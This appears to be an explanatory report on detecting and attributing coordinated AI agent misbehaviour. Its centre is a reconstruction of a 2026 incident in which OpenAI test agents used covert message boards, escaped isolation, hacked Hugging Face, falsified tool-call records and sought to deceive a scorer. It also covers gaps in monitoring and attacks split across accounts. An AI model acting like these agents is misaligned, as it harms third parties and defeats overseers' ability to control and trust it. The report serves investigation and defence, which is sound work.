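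Pooling evidence across accounts instead of keeping it per account also made a large difference. With perfect knowledge of each request, a monitor that pooled all the evidence stopped every attack but refused 22 percent of the matching harmless requests. A monitor that kept a separate record for each identity refused none of those harmless requests, but it stopped no attacks because the attacker used a new identity each time.

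The practical monitors did worse. Sun and colleagues allowed each to refuse at most 1 percent of the matching harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best monitor that met both limits let 97.6 percent of attacks through. Adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor stopped no attacks.

That result is weak evidence about the clustering monitor as its designers built it, because the adapted version used a very small language model as its judge and showed it only the first 400 characters of each request. In the harmless cases, an artificial introduction filled most of those characters. The theoretical result is more serious because it holds regardless of the model's quality, though it depends on how much harmful and harmless requests overlap. When matching harmless requests were scarce, one monitor cut the success rate of first attempts to about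 40 percent, but the rate rose to 84 percent with five attempts.

This helps reconcile the two sets of findings. Clustering can pick out the pieces of a security puzzle because they are fairly unusual among ordinary coding requests. The steps of the customer-data theft don't stand out in this way, so a monitor with access only to the requests' text would have great difficulty recognising the theft. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), another benchmark of divided tasks, still describes good defences as an open research question.

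Sun and colleagues conclude that the provider needs evidence from outside the requests, such as payment records or reliable links between identities, or has to make new identities and repeated attempts expensive. The company in the four-session example has such evidence in its record of the customer file. A provider that serves strangers usually lacks such evidence, but it can look at timing.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes how a program that spreads work over many API keys leaves a pattern in the keys' activity. Suppose eight workers take turns using a list of 40 keys. At most eight keys are busy at any moment, keys close together on the list tend to be busy together, and the total number of busy keys stays unusually steady. A provider could use this pattern to link the keys even if every request looked harmless. The method needs enough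 traffic for a pattern to form, so it works much better on large pools of accounts than on three accounts that each act once.

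## Reconstructing a coordinated incident from its logs

When monitoring misses a plan divided among agents, investigators have to reconstruct it afterwards from the remaining records. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their analysis of how the agents had worked together on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

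OpenAI had launched every agent itself, so the investigators already knew who ran them. They had to work out which agents took part, in what order they acted, and which influenced the others.

### The course of the incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages in folder names in Artifactory, the shared package repository.

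| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 starts the main message board |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | The same agent finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and then asks the board for credentials |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent called 38148c finds working credentials and posts them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | 38148c obtains internal data from a Hugging Face server |
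| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |

Within hours of finding the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

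### Choosing which transcripts to read

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of the relevant transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). It first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For METR's last visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the address of the message board and found 1,196. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

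Searching for the board's address works well when a plan is divided among agents, because it finds an agent that only asked for help as readily as one that broke into a server. But it finds only agents that used a channel the investigators already know about. It is unclear why the earlier search missed so many agents, since its list of signs also included the board's address.

The board also needed sorting, because the part of the repository that contained it had about 20 million entries. Agents began their messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order and showed these first. About 1.2 million entries began this way, but most were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembly, they came to roughly 6,000 files. METR and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found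 nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

### Rebuilding the timestamps

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions, so an investigator who finds the same idea in two transcripts can't tell which agent had it first.

METR looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date. It then estimated the times in between from the number of steps:

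estimated time = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (s − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁)

Here s is the step whose time is being estimated, and t₁ and t₂ are the times the agent saw at steps s₁ and s₂. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260. Step 220 is a third of the way between them, so the estimate is 14:10. The formula assumes that every step takes equally long. If the agent had spent the first 25 minutes running one program, step 220 would have happened at about 14:27.

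To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and stretches with many of them were therefore over-represented. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

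Timestamps this accurate are enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on the same morning, but not always which agent acted first. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent that publicised a way to do it, but METR could not rule out that its timestamps had put them in the wrong order.

### From messages to writers, readers and assignments

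METR next connected the messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A language model went through each stretch of each transcript and picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A message counted as read only if the agent had done something with it. METR then matched the written messages with the read ones to rebuild part of the provenance graph, which nobody had recorded at the time.

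For example, PHASEONE10841 asked the board for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, and 38148c posted some the next day. 38148c noted in its reasoning that it had to report to "MARB", so METR inferred that an agent called MARB051 had given it the job. METR added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not check it. The request and the posting are well supported, but it is only likely that MARB051 assigned the job.

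Reading the agents' reasoning also helped distinguish influence from coincidence. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on the evening of 9 July, and another did so about five hours later. METR treats the second mailbox as an independent invention because the agent described it in its reasoning as a new convention that it might introduce. The times alone could not rule out copying. Later, a different agent inspected a mailbox seven minutes after it was created and wrote that it would use the same convention, which is good evidence of copying.

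The matched database contained about 110,000 apparently separate messages, more than the agents had posted. It included some messages twice and probably many that agents had tried and failed to send, so it is more useful for following events than for counting them.

For the counts, METR sorted the board's entries with simple text rules. An entry that began with "zzASK" was a question, for example, and one that began with "zzHOLD" told other agents to wait. For 7 to 13 July, the rules gave these totals:

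| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming or assigning a job | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

These rules identify a question but not the project it belongs to, so METR had another model classify messages by project from their context. The model could not reliably distinguish efforts to alter transcripts from efforts to trick the scorer directly, so METR merged the two categories.

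The assignments showed which agents were coordinators. The most prominent was an agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It took over the work of PHASEONE10841, which had the same task but a smaller remaining budget, and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 agents that METR chose at random had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 17 to 48 percent.

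PHASEONE[big] did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, however. Other agents, including JAN183411, divided up that work, and many participants joined without orders. METR had a model classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. The model found an assignment or division of labour in only 25 cases, but an interest in the scorer in 97. Even a perfect record of who gave orders to whom would therefore have missed much of the campaign. Most participants shared the board and a similar problem to solve.

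The figure of 700 attackers also depends on what counts as taking part. METR included agents whose activities clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. An investigator who counted only agents that ran code on Hugging Face's servers would report far fewer.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

An investigator can't tell from a set of transcripts alone how many are missing. METR could check because the board was a separate record of the same events. It picked messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. If such a search finds the writers of 30 percent of the sampled messages, the transcripts cover roughly 30 percent of the activity on the board.

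| Transcripts | Who searched | Messages sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | METR | 15 about the attack | Writer found for 3 |
| About 285 | OpenAI, more thoroughly | The same 15 | Writer found for 6 |
| About 285 | OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | Writer found for 25 percent |
| About 1,300 | METR | 100 of any kind except files | Exact action found for 93, only the agent for about 6, neither for 1 |

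METR's result of 3 out of 15 is compatible with coverage anywhere between about 7 and 45 percent. OpenAI's larger sample narrowed this range, and after allowing for writers that its search had missed, OpenAI put coverage near 30 percent. The second search of METR's 15 messages had found twice as many writers as the first, so a failed search is weak evidence that a transcript is missing. The test will therefore underestimate coverage unless the search also produces false matches.

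Where METR could identify the agent but not the action, the transcript had usually ended before the agent sent the message, or a technical fault had erased that part. METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity and the transcripts capture a little over 90 percent of it. The sample alone does not quite support the first figure, because 99 matches out of 100 are also compatible with a true share of about 95 percent, but even the lowest plausible share is far above 30 percent.

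With 285 transcripts, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. It needed the larger set to put the large joint projects in order and to discover that agents had falsified some of their own records.

The test also can't reveal an agent that read the board without posting or one that communicated somewhere else, because it starts from messages on that one board. If a campaign had no shared board, investigators would need another independent record to sample from, such as a file server's access log.

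### Lost activity, other channels and misleading names

Some of the activity is missing because the agents' containers reset. A reset erased the recent part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but left its messages on the board. One agent noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. METR estimated, without tracing messages, that resets had erased 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also ended early for unknown reasons.

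The agents also left messages elsewhere in Artifactory, shared files through an outside service and exchanged data through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory, and METR's searches suggest that channels outside Artifactory carried only a small part of the total. Less is known about the period before the attack. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which removed an earlier board. OpenAI had preserved the old storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the change.

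The investigators also had to rely on names the agents had chosen for themselves. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the joint projects, and learned only on its last visit that it was an agent's name. Until then, METR also could not be sure that each name belonged to a single agent. Merging accounts with similar names would have wrongly joined the agents 23619E and 23619B, which probably took the number from a task they shared.

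Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR found 429 signed messages and 19 agents that had published keys. Valid signatures can link messages by showing that the same key signed them. But nothing outside the board confirmed who owned a key, so the investigators still needed the transcripts to connect a name to a particular run.

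### Falsified tool calls

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, the record of a tool call did not match what the agent had done. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to be able to deceive the scorer, and METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people. It found no case in which an agent succeeded in rewriting an earlier part of its transcript.

The true number is probably higher, because the model that searched for falsified calls missed at least one known case. METR also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but a successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript. METR argues against this possibility because it would expect to see some attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. That is reasonable for agents that were developing their methods on an open board, where others could read about each advance, but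 it would be less convincing for an agent that arrived with a finished method.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. These findings could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

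An investigator can guard against falsified calls by comparing transcripts with records that the agents could not reach. If a transcript shows a harmless command while a network log shows an upload at the same moment, the network log is more trustworthy. The board was only a partial safeguard. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to Artifactory, so the agents could have changed entries before then. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

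### AI agents as analysts

The AI agents that did most of METR's reading ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. They used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes the paradox that investigating powerful AI may require relying on AI.

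The reliance was especially awkward because about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the others ran an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR could not question it or reproduce its behaviour in experiments.

METR describes several ways in which the analysts fell short:

- They made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
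- They tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.
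- They might have lied. METR noticed no case of this, but doubts that it would have detected one.

Findings that METR could check against another record are therefore more reliable than the analysts' judgments about motives. The timestamps passed a test against 139,000 known times, and a traced message can be checked against a transcript. METR did not have time to inspect in any detail how the agents' reasons for joining the attack were classified.

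OpenAI's report and the one by METR and Redwood explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR and Redwood said the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to trick the scorer, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They classified this as the main motive of about 60 percent of the sampled agents, and getting solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive of about 30 percent. The agents discovered early on how to produce any flag, which supports METR and Redwood's explanation without relying on their classification, whose percentages are much less certain.

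METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that people alone could not have done the work in the time available. Future investigators could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to models from different developers and having people examine the disagreements. They could also plant known events in the data to measure how many the analysts find.

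### Limits on scope and access

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the attack, covering 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the agents' activity in May, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had developed during training. METR had wanted more than this, and in July had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, including of the agents' motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

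Critics objected that the scope was too narrow and the team too small. They also argued that an investigation is not truly independent if the company being investigated can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

METR does not appear to have answered these critics directly, but its report addresses part of the objection. In it, METR acknowledges that it was concerned about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers, and that this influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction. METR still stands by its conclusions, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits.

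OpenAI also invited the team back twice and supplied the data that exposed the gaps in the earlier set. A company determined to hide the agents' behaviour would be unlikely to do this, so the critics' case against METR's findings about the attack is weaker than their case against the choice of subject. METR had no mandate to examine why OpenAI failed to stop the agents sooner, and OpenAI's own account is the main source on that question.

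### Why the early alerts stayed separate

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were working together. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

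On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to Artifactory that it stopped working. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new work and reported the vulnerability to Artifactory's developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

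Responders had a plausible explanation for each alert on its own. The scan came from an evaluation that was supposed to involve hacking, and the outage came from a compromised server. They therefore dealt with the server and its credentials but not with the agents' tendency to cooperate. The internal research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced such communication, so replacing the server could not remove the tendency.

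The information also did not reach the people who could have connected the alerts. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or understand the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI adds that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents. Unauthorised cooperation between agents was not yet a defined reason to escalate a case.

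Agents had created two administrator accounts in Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, so a search for new administrators during the investigation of the scan would probably have exposed the break-in eight days earlier. A responder on 5 July who had read the file on the scan would also have learned about the board. These connections are easier to see in hindsight. Many workloads used Artifactory, so a rule that linked every alert involving it would also have linked unrelated faults.

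OpenAI also could not count on the agents to report one another. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Many agents, however, wrote explicitly in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so a monitor reading one transcript at a time could have caught some of them. The sub-agents in the 2025 espionage case would have been harder to catch this way because their jobs looked legitimate. OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on its internal coding agents rather than on research evaluations.

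OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew the signs of that incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one. In a separate three-week test, a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned behaviour.

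OpenAI is also adding unauthorised coordination between agents to the events that require escalation. Staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders who found the message board on 27 June would probably have had to pause the evaluation.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But its report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue, or why their discovery of the board went no further. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) criticises the report for lacking self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

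## Matching evidence between organisations and naming who is responsible

OpenAI knew it had launched the agents it was investigating. Hugging Face knew only that an AI-driven intruder had broken in, which it announced on 16 July 2026. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Neither company yet realised that the other held records of the same attack.

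### The match of 20 July

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory, the package repository its agents had taken over. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders traced one attack on Artifactory to a file on an outside storage platform, and found that agents had used a single account there to store stolen data and attack tools. The files from that account included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July to have them replaced.

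Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It said it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account during its investigation.

| Found by both companies | How two unrelated intruders might share it |
|---|---|
| Two stolen credentials | Both copied them from the same leak |
| The hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server | The second intruder came across the name elsewhere, or planted it |
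| One account on the storage platform | Both used the same exposed login |

Similar behaviour would have been much weaker evidence than a shared credential, because many intruders look for exposed passwords and then work towards administrator access. If one unrelated intrusion in ten follows that pattern, seeing it twice can raise the odds of a common source at most tenfold. A credential is a long random string, so two unrelated intruders would have the same one only if they got it from the same place. If that happens in one unrelated pair in 100,000, a shared credential can raise the odds by a factor of up to 100,000.

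However, the three items are not fully independent. The storage account belonged to an outside user whose login was already exposed on the internet, and agents had publicly stored at least one attack file there. A stranger who found the account might have picked up the Hugging Face credentials and the hostname together. OpenAI's report accordingly says the credentials made a common incident "possible" and that the other two items further supported it. The agents' transcripts later provided direct evidence, because they contained the commands agents had run on Hugging Face's servers.

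Attacks on the same target by agents with the same owner are not necessarily part of one campaign. On 26 May, OpenAI agents used six exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and a small web proxy on the site. The May activity came from an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting it to the July attack.

### What outsiders could establish from public traces

Outside researchers looking for more such activity had no access to OpenAI's logs. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki, where agents had shared answers to timed research tasks. The agents used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half the accounts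 had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26.

Anybody can choose a name like that, so the timing is better evidence. The first visits to the wiki from internet addresses connected with OpenAI came on 21 June. The agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, but abruptly stopped on 22 June, except for some edits on 1 and 2 July. An impostor would have had no obvious way of knowing about the visits. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, as Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports.

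The wiki then helped explain an older case. In May, somebody had flooded RubyGems, the package service for the Ruby programming language, with packages. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed unnamed "threat actors". Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) argue in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the packages came from OpenAI's agents. A detector classed sampled packages as entirely machine-written, which points to AI but not to any particular developer. Hundreds of package names contained "oai", and 15 packages listed "oai" as their author.

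In *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, Constantin (2026) says the strongest link is that in June the RubyGems agents were reaching 49 of the same files as the agents in the wiki case. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviewed the evidence on his blog, also found this overlap the most convincing point. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved and called their tasks benign. RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages.

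Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found a third set of traces. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines public records from a service that opens a web address for a user and checks it for threats. Agents apparently used the service to reach pages they could not open themselves. The records contain about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, including attempts to hack three providers of public data.

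| Activity | Date (2026 unless stated) | Judgment | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Data USA, a statistics site | 28 May | Linked to the wiki agents | Shared targets, tactics and timing |
| Attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Linked to the wiki agents | Shared targets, tactics and timing |
| Attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Not linked | Conduct resembles the other two attempts |
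| Searches for theme-park and Thai government data | November 2025 | Possible early activity, with lower confidence | Some of the same sources, but simpler methods |

In March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement figures put a small program into a web address after simpler requests had failed. From mid-April onwards, thousands of scans used the same technique. They went to many of the wiki agents' data sources, and their number fell sharply on the same day as activity on the wiki.

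The Transluce researchers saw no sign that any of the three hacking attempts had succeeded, but warned that the public records might not show a success. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into government websites. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the agents had downloaded unpublished statistics from the health agency, and that OpenAI acknowledged activity on several government sites. The researchers had named the right developer but could not see how much access its agents had gained.

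OpenAI's confirmations are a good sign for this kind of research, but they provide little evidence about its error rate. The researchers published the cases they found most convincing, and only the developer could check them. If the researchers had blamed OpenAI for another company's agents, OpenAI would have had to deny it, and outsiders could not easily have tested the denial.

### Rival explanations

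Instances of one model that get similar tasks are likely to search the same sources, try the same tricks and even choose similar names without being in contact. Careful investigators need to consider that the agents may have acted independently, that they may have come from another developer, or that somebody may have been imitating them.

A shared habit can be misleading evidence that groups of agents communicated. In July, agents on the Artifactory board put "zz" at the start of their messages. On the wiki, an agent had created a backup page starting with "ZZZ" on 19 June, because a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the prefix to the wiki. But at least two RubyGems packages had names starting with "zz", and the last known upload there was on 18 June, the day before the wiki page was created. The shared prefix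 therefore does not show that the groups communicated. Agents may have picked up the habit earlier in training, or arrived at it separately because "zz" comes last in a sorted list.

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, proposed a method for such cases in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well is no help in choosing, however striking it looks. For the link between the web scans and the wiki agents, the table might be:

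| Evidence | One cooperating group | Separate groups from one developer | Another developer's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenious ways round access limits | Expected | Expected | Quite possible |
| Many of the same data sources | Expected | Expected if the tasks were similar | Less likely |
| Activity collapses on the same day | Expected | Expected if the developer stopped both | Unlikely |

The first row hardly separates the explanations, because other developers' agents misbehave too. AInauten, a German AI news site, reports that Anthropic's agents have also tried to hack real targets without permission. The collapse on a single day is good evidence that one developer was behind the activity, but that developer could have shut down two separate groups at once. To check whether the agents were cooperating, an investigator would look for something that had passed between the groups, such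 as a password that one agent posted on the wiki and another then used in a scan.

The same reasoning explains why investigators treat the wiki agents as separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had to escape from an isolated environment. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Reuters that the two cases were unrelated. OpenAI had an interest in saying so because it was defending its decision to leave the wiki out of its incident report, but the outside researchers reached the same view.

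### Three statements of confidence

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a matter of degree. Investigators examine how an intrusion worked technically, what the attackers were doing, and who was responsible and why. They can have good evidence at one of these levels and still be uncertain about another. For AI agents, it makes sense for investigators to state separately how confident they are about the plan, the controller and the responsible party.

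Suppose the company in the four-session example is 90 percent sure that sessions 1 to 3 served one plan. If they did, it is 80 percent sure that one person controlled all three accounts. If one person did, it is 70 percent sure that this person was responsible and was not carrying out somebody else's orders. The chance that all three statements hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. If the company reported only "90 percent confidence", readers might think it was 90 percent sure who was responsible.

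*Intelligence Community Directive 203* gives US intelligence agencies a common vocabulary for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent, with matching terms for improbable events. The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can judge something likely but have low confidence in that judgment if it rests on one doubtful record.

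In these terms, a reasonable reading of the public evidence on the OpenAI cases would be:

| Records compared | One plan? | One controller? | Is OpenAI responsible for both? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July message board and the Hugging Face attack | Almost certain | Unlikely | Almost certain | High |
| The wiki and the Hugging Face attack | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Almost certain | Moderate |
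| The wiki and the New Mexico attempt | Roughly even chance | Unlikely | Likely | Low |

The controller here means whoever directed the unauthorised activity. OpenAI had launched all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but many of them joined the attack without orders, so it probably had no single controller. Another analyst might move some of these entries by a step, especially in the last row, but because the judgments are separate, readers could see where the two analysts disagreed.

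### Responsibility when no person intended the plan

Intent normally helps to decide who is to blame for an attack, but according to OpenAI, nobody at the company intended the agents' actions. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that a machine that learns can act in ways its maker could not have predicted, and that it is then unfair to hold the maker morally responsible.

The argument is weak for the July attack, because OpenAI's staff had already caught agents using message boards and getting round network limits in May and June. Staff may not have been able to foresee the exact attack, but they could have foreseen further attempts to get out. The argument is stronger for the first agent that left a note in Artifactory, because nobody had yet seen such behaviour there.

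The law can also assign responsibility without intent. Negligence depends on whether a reasonably careful organisation would have foreseen and prevented the harm. Strict liability, which courts apply to some dangerous activities, does not depend on care. Under either standard, investigators can help most by listing who launched the agents, who set their tasks and permissions, who received warnings, and who could have stopped them. These may be different parties when the agents belong to a customer. For example, a contractor might launch an agent that runs on a provider's model and misuses permissions that the contractor's client granted.

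An AI developer's responsibility for its agents continues after an incident. The RubyGems researchers say OpenAI had not told the service about its agents' part in the flood of packages. Willison points out that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or found it and kept quiet, and that both would be bad. The remedies differ, because the first would be a failure to link the agents' actions and the second a failure to disclose them.

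### When the evidence points at an innocent user

Agents regularly act through other people's accounts. Besides the exposed Hugging Face credentials, Nolan reports that agents used other people's access keys to query an FBI site for crime statistics. One key was on an obscure code-sharing page, and another user's key ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University. As with the Hugging Face users, the account names would have pointed to people who were careless at most.

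The owner of the storage account in the July attack was in the same position, as was Modal, a cloud company named in early accounts because the agents had launched their attack from a program on its platform. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported a corrected version, in which Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised and the weak point was a customer's unprotected application.

Modal could get a correction because it is a company that can object publicly. A person who loses an account needs a formal way to appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act is one model. It requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend a user, and to have qualified staff supervise complaints rather than leave them to software. A provider that suspends a group of linked accounts should also let each user contest the link. The user of account B could admit to reformatting the customer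 file and still show that somebody else had asked for it.

A full explanation would show attackers which similarities to avoid. The provider could instead tell the user what kind of evidence it relied on, such as a shared payment method or file, and let an independent reviewer see the details. During the appeal, it could block only the risky actions, such as uploads to outside addresses. If it has told other organisations about the link, it also has to send them any correction, because otherwise a user who wins the appeal may stay banned elsewhere.

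### Comparing records without exchanging them

OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence by talking to each other, after one had a reason to contact the other. Two providers that wanted to check routinely for attackers they have in common would have to compare records about many innocent customers. *Private set intersection* lets them find the entries that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. One of the oldest methods dates to a 1986 paper by the cryptographer Catherine Meadows.

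Suppose both companies have the same stolen credential. They first turn it into a number with the same public formula, and the result is 2. Each company also chooses a secret number, 3 for OpenAI and 5 for Hugging Face. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23:

1. OpenAI calculates 2³ = 8 and sends 8.
2. Hugging Face calculates 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9, and sends 9.
3. Hugging Face raises the 8 it received to the power 5, which leaves 16.
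4. OpenAI raises the 9 it received to the power 3, which also leaves 16.

The results agree because both equal 2¹⁵. A credential that starts as 3 would end as 12, so it would not match. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work out the other's secret or the entries it doesn't hold itself.

Exchanging ordinary hashes would be simpler, and it would be safe enough for long random credentials, but not for IP addresses or phone numbers. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can quickly hash them all and look up which ones are on the other company's list. The same method works on phone numbers.

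Private set intersection finds only exact matches, so an extra space or a different way of writing an address hides a shared entry. A dishonest participant can also add guesses to its list, such as the email addresses of a rival's likely customers, and learn which ones the rival holds. Limiting the length of lists and auditing where their entries came from reduce this risk.

A match on a common value, such as a network block, is equally weak evidence whether it is found within one provider or across several, so matching between providers is best limited to rare values, such as stolen credentials and the addresses of attackers' own servers.

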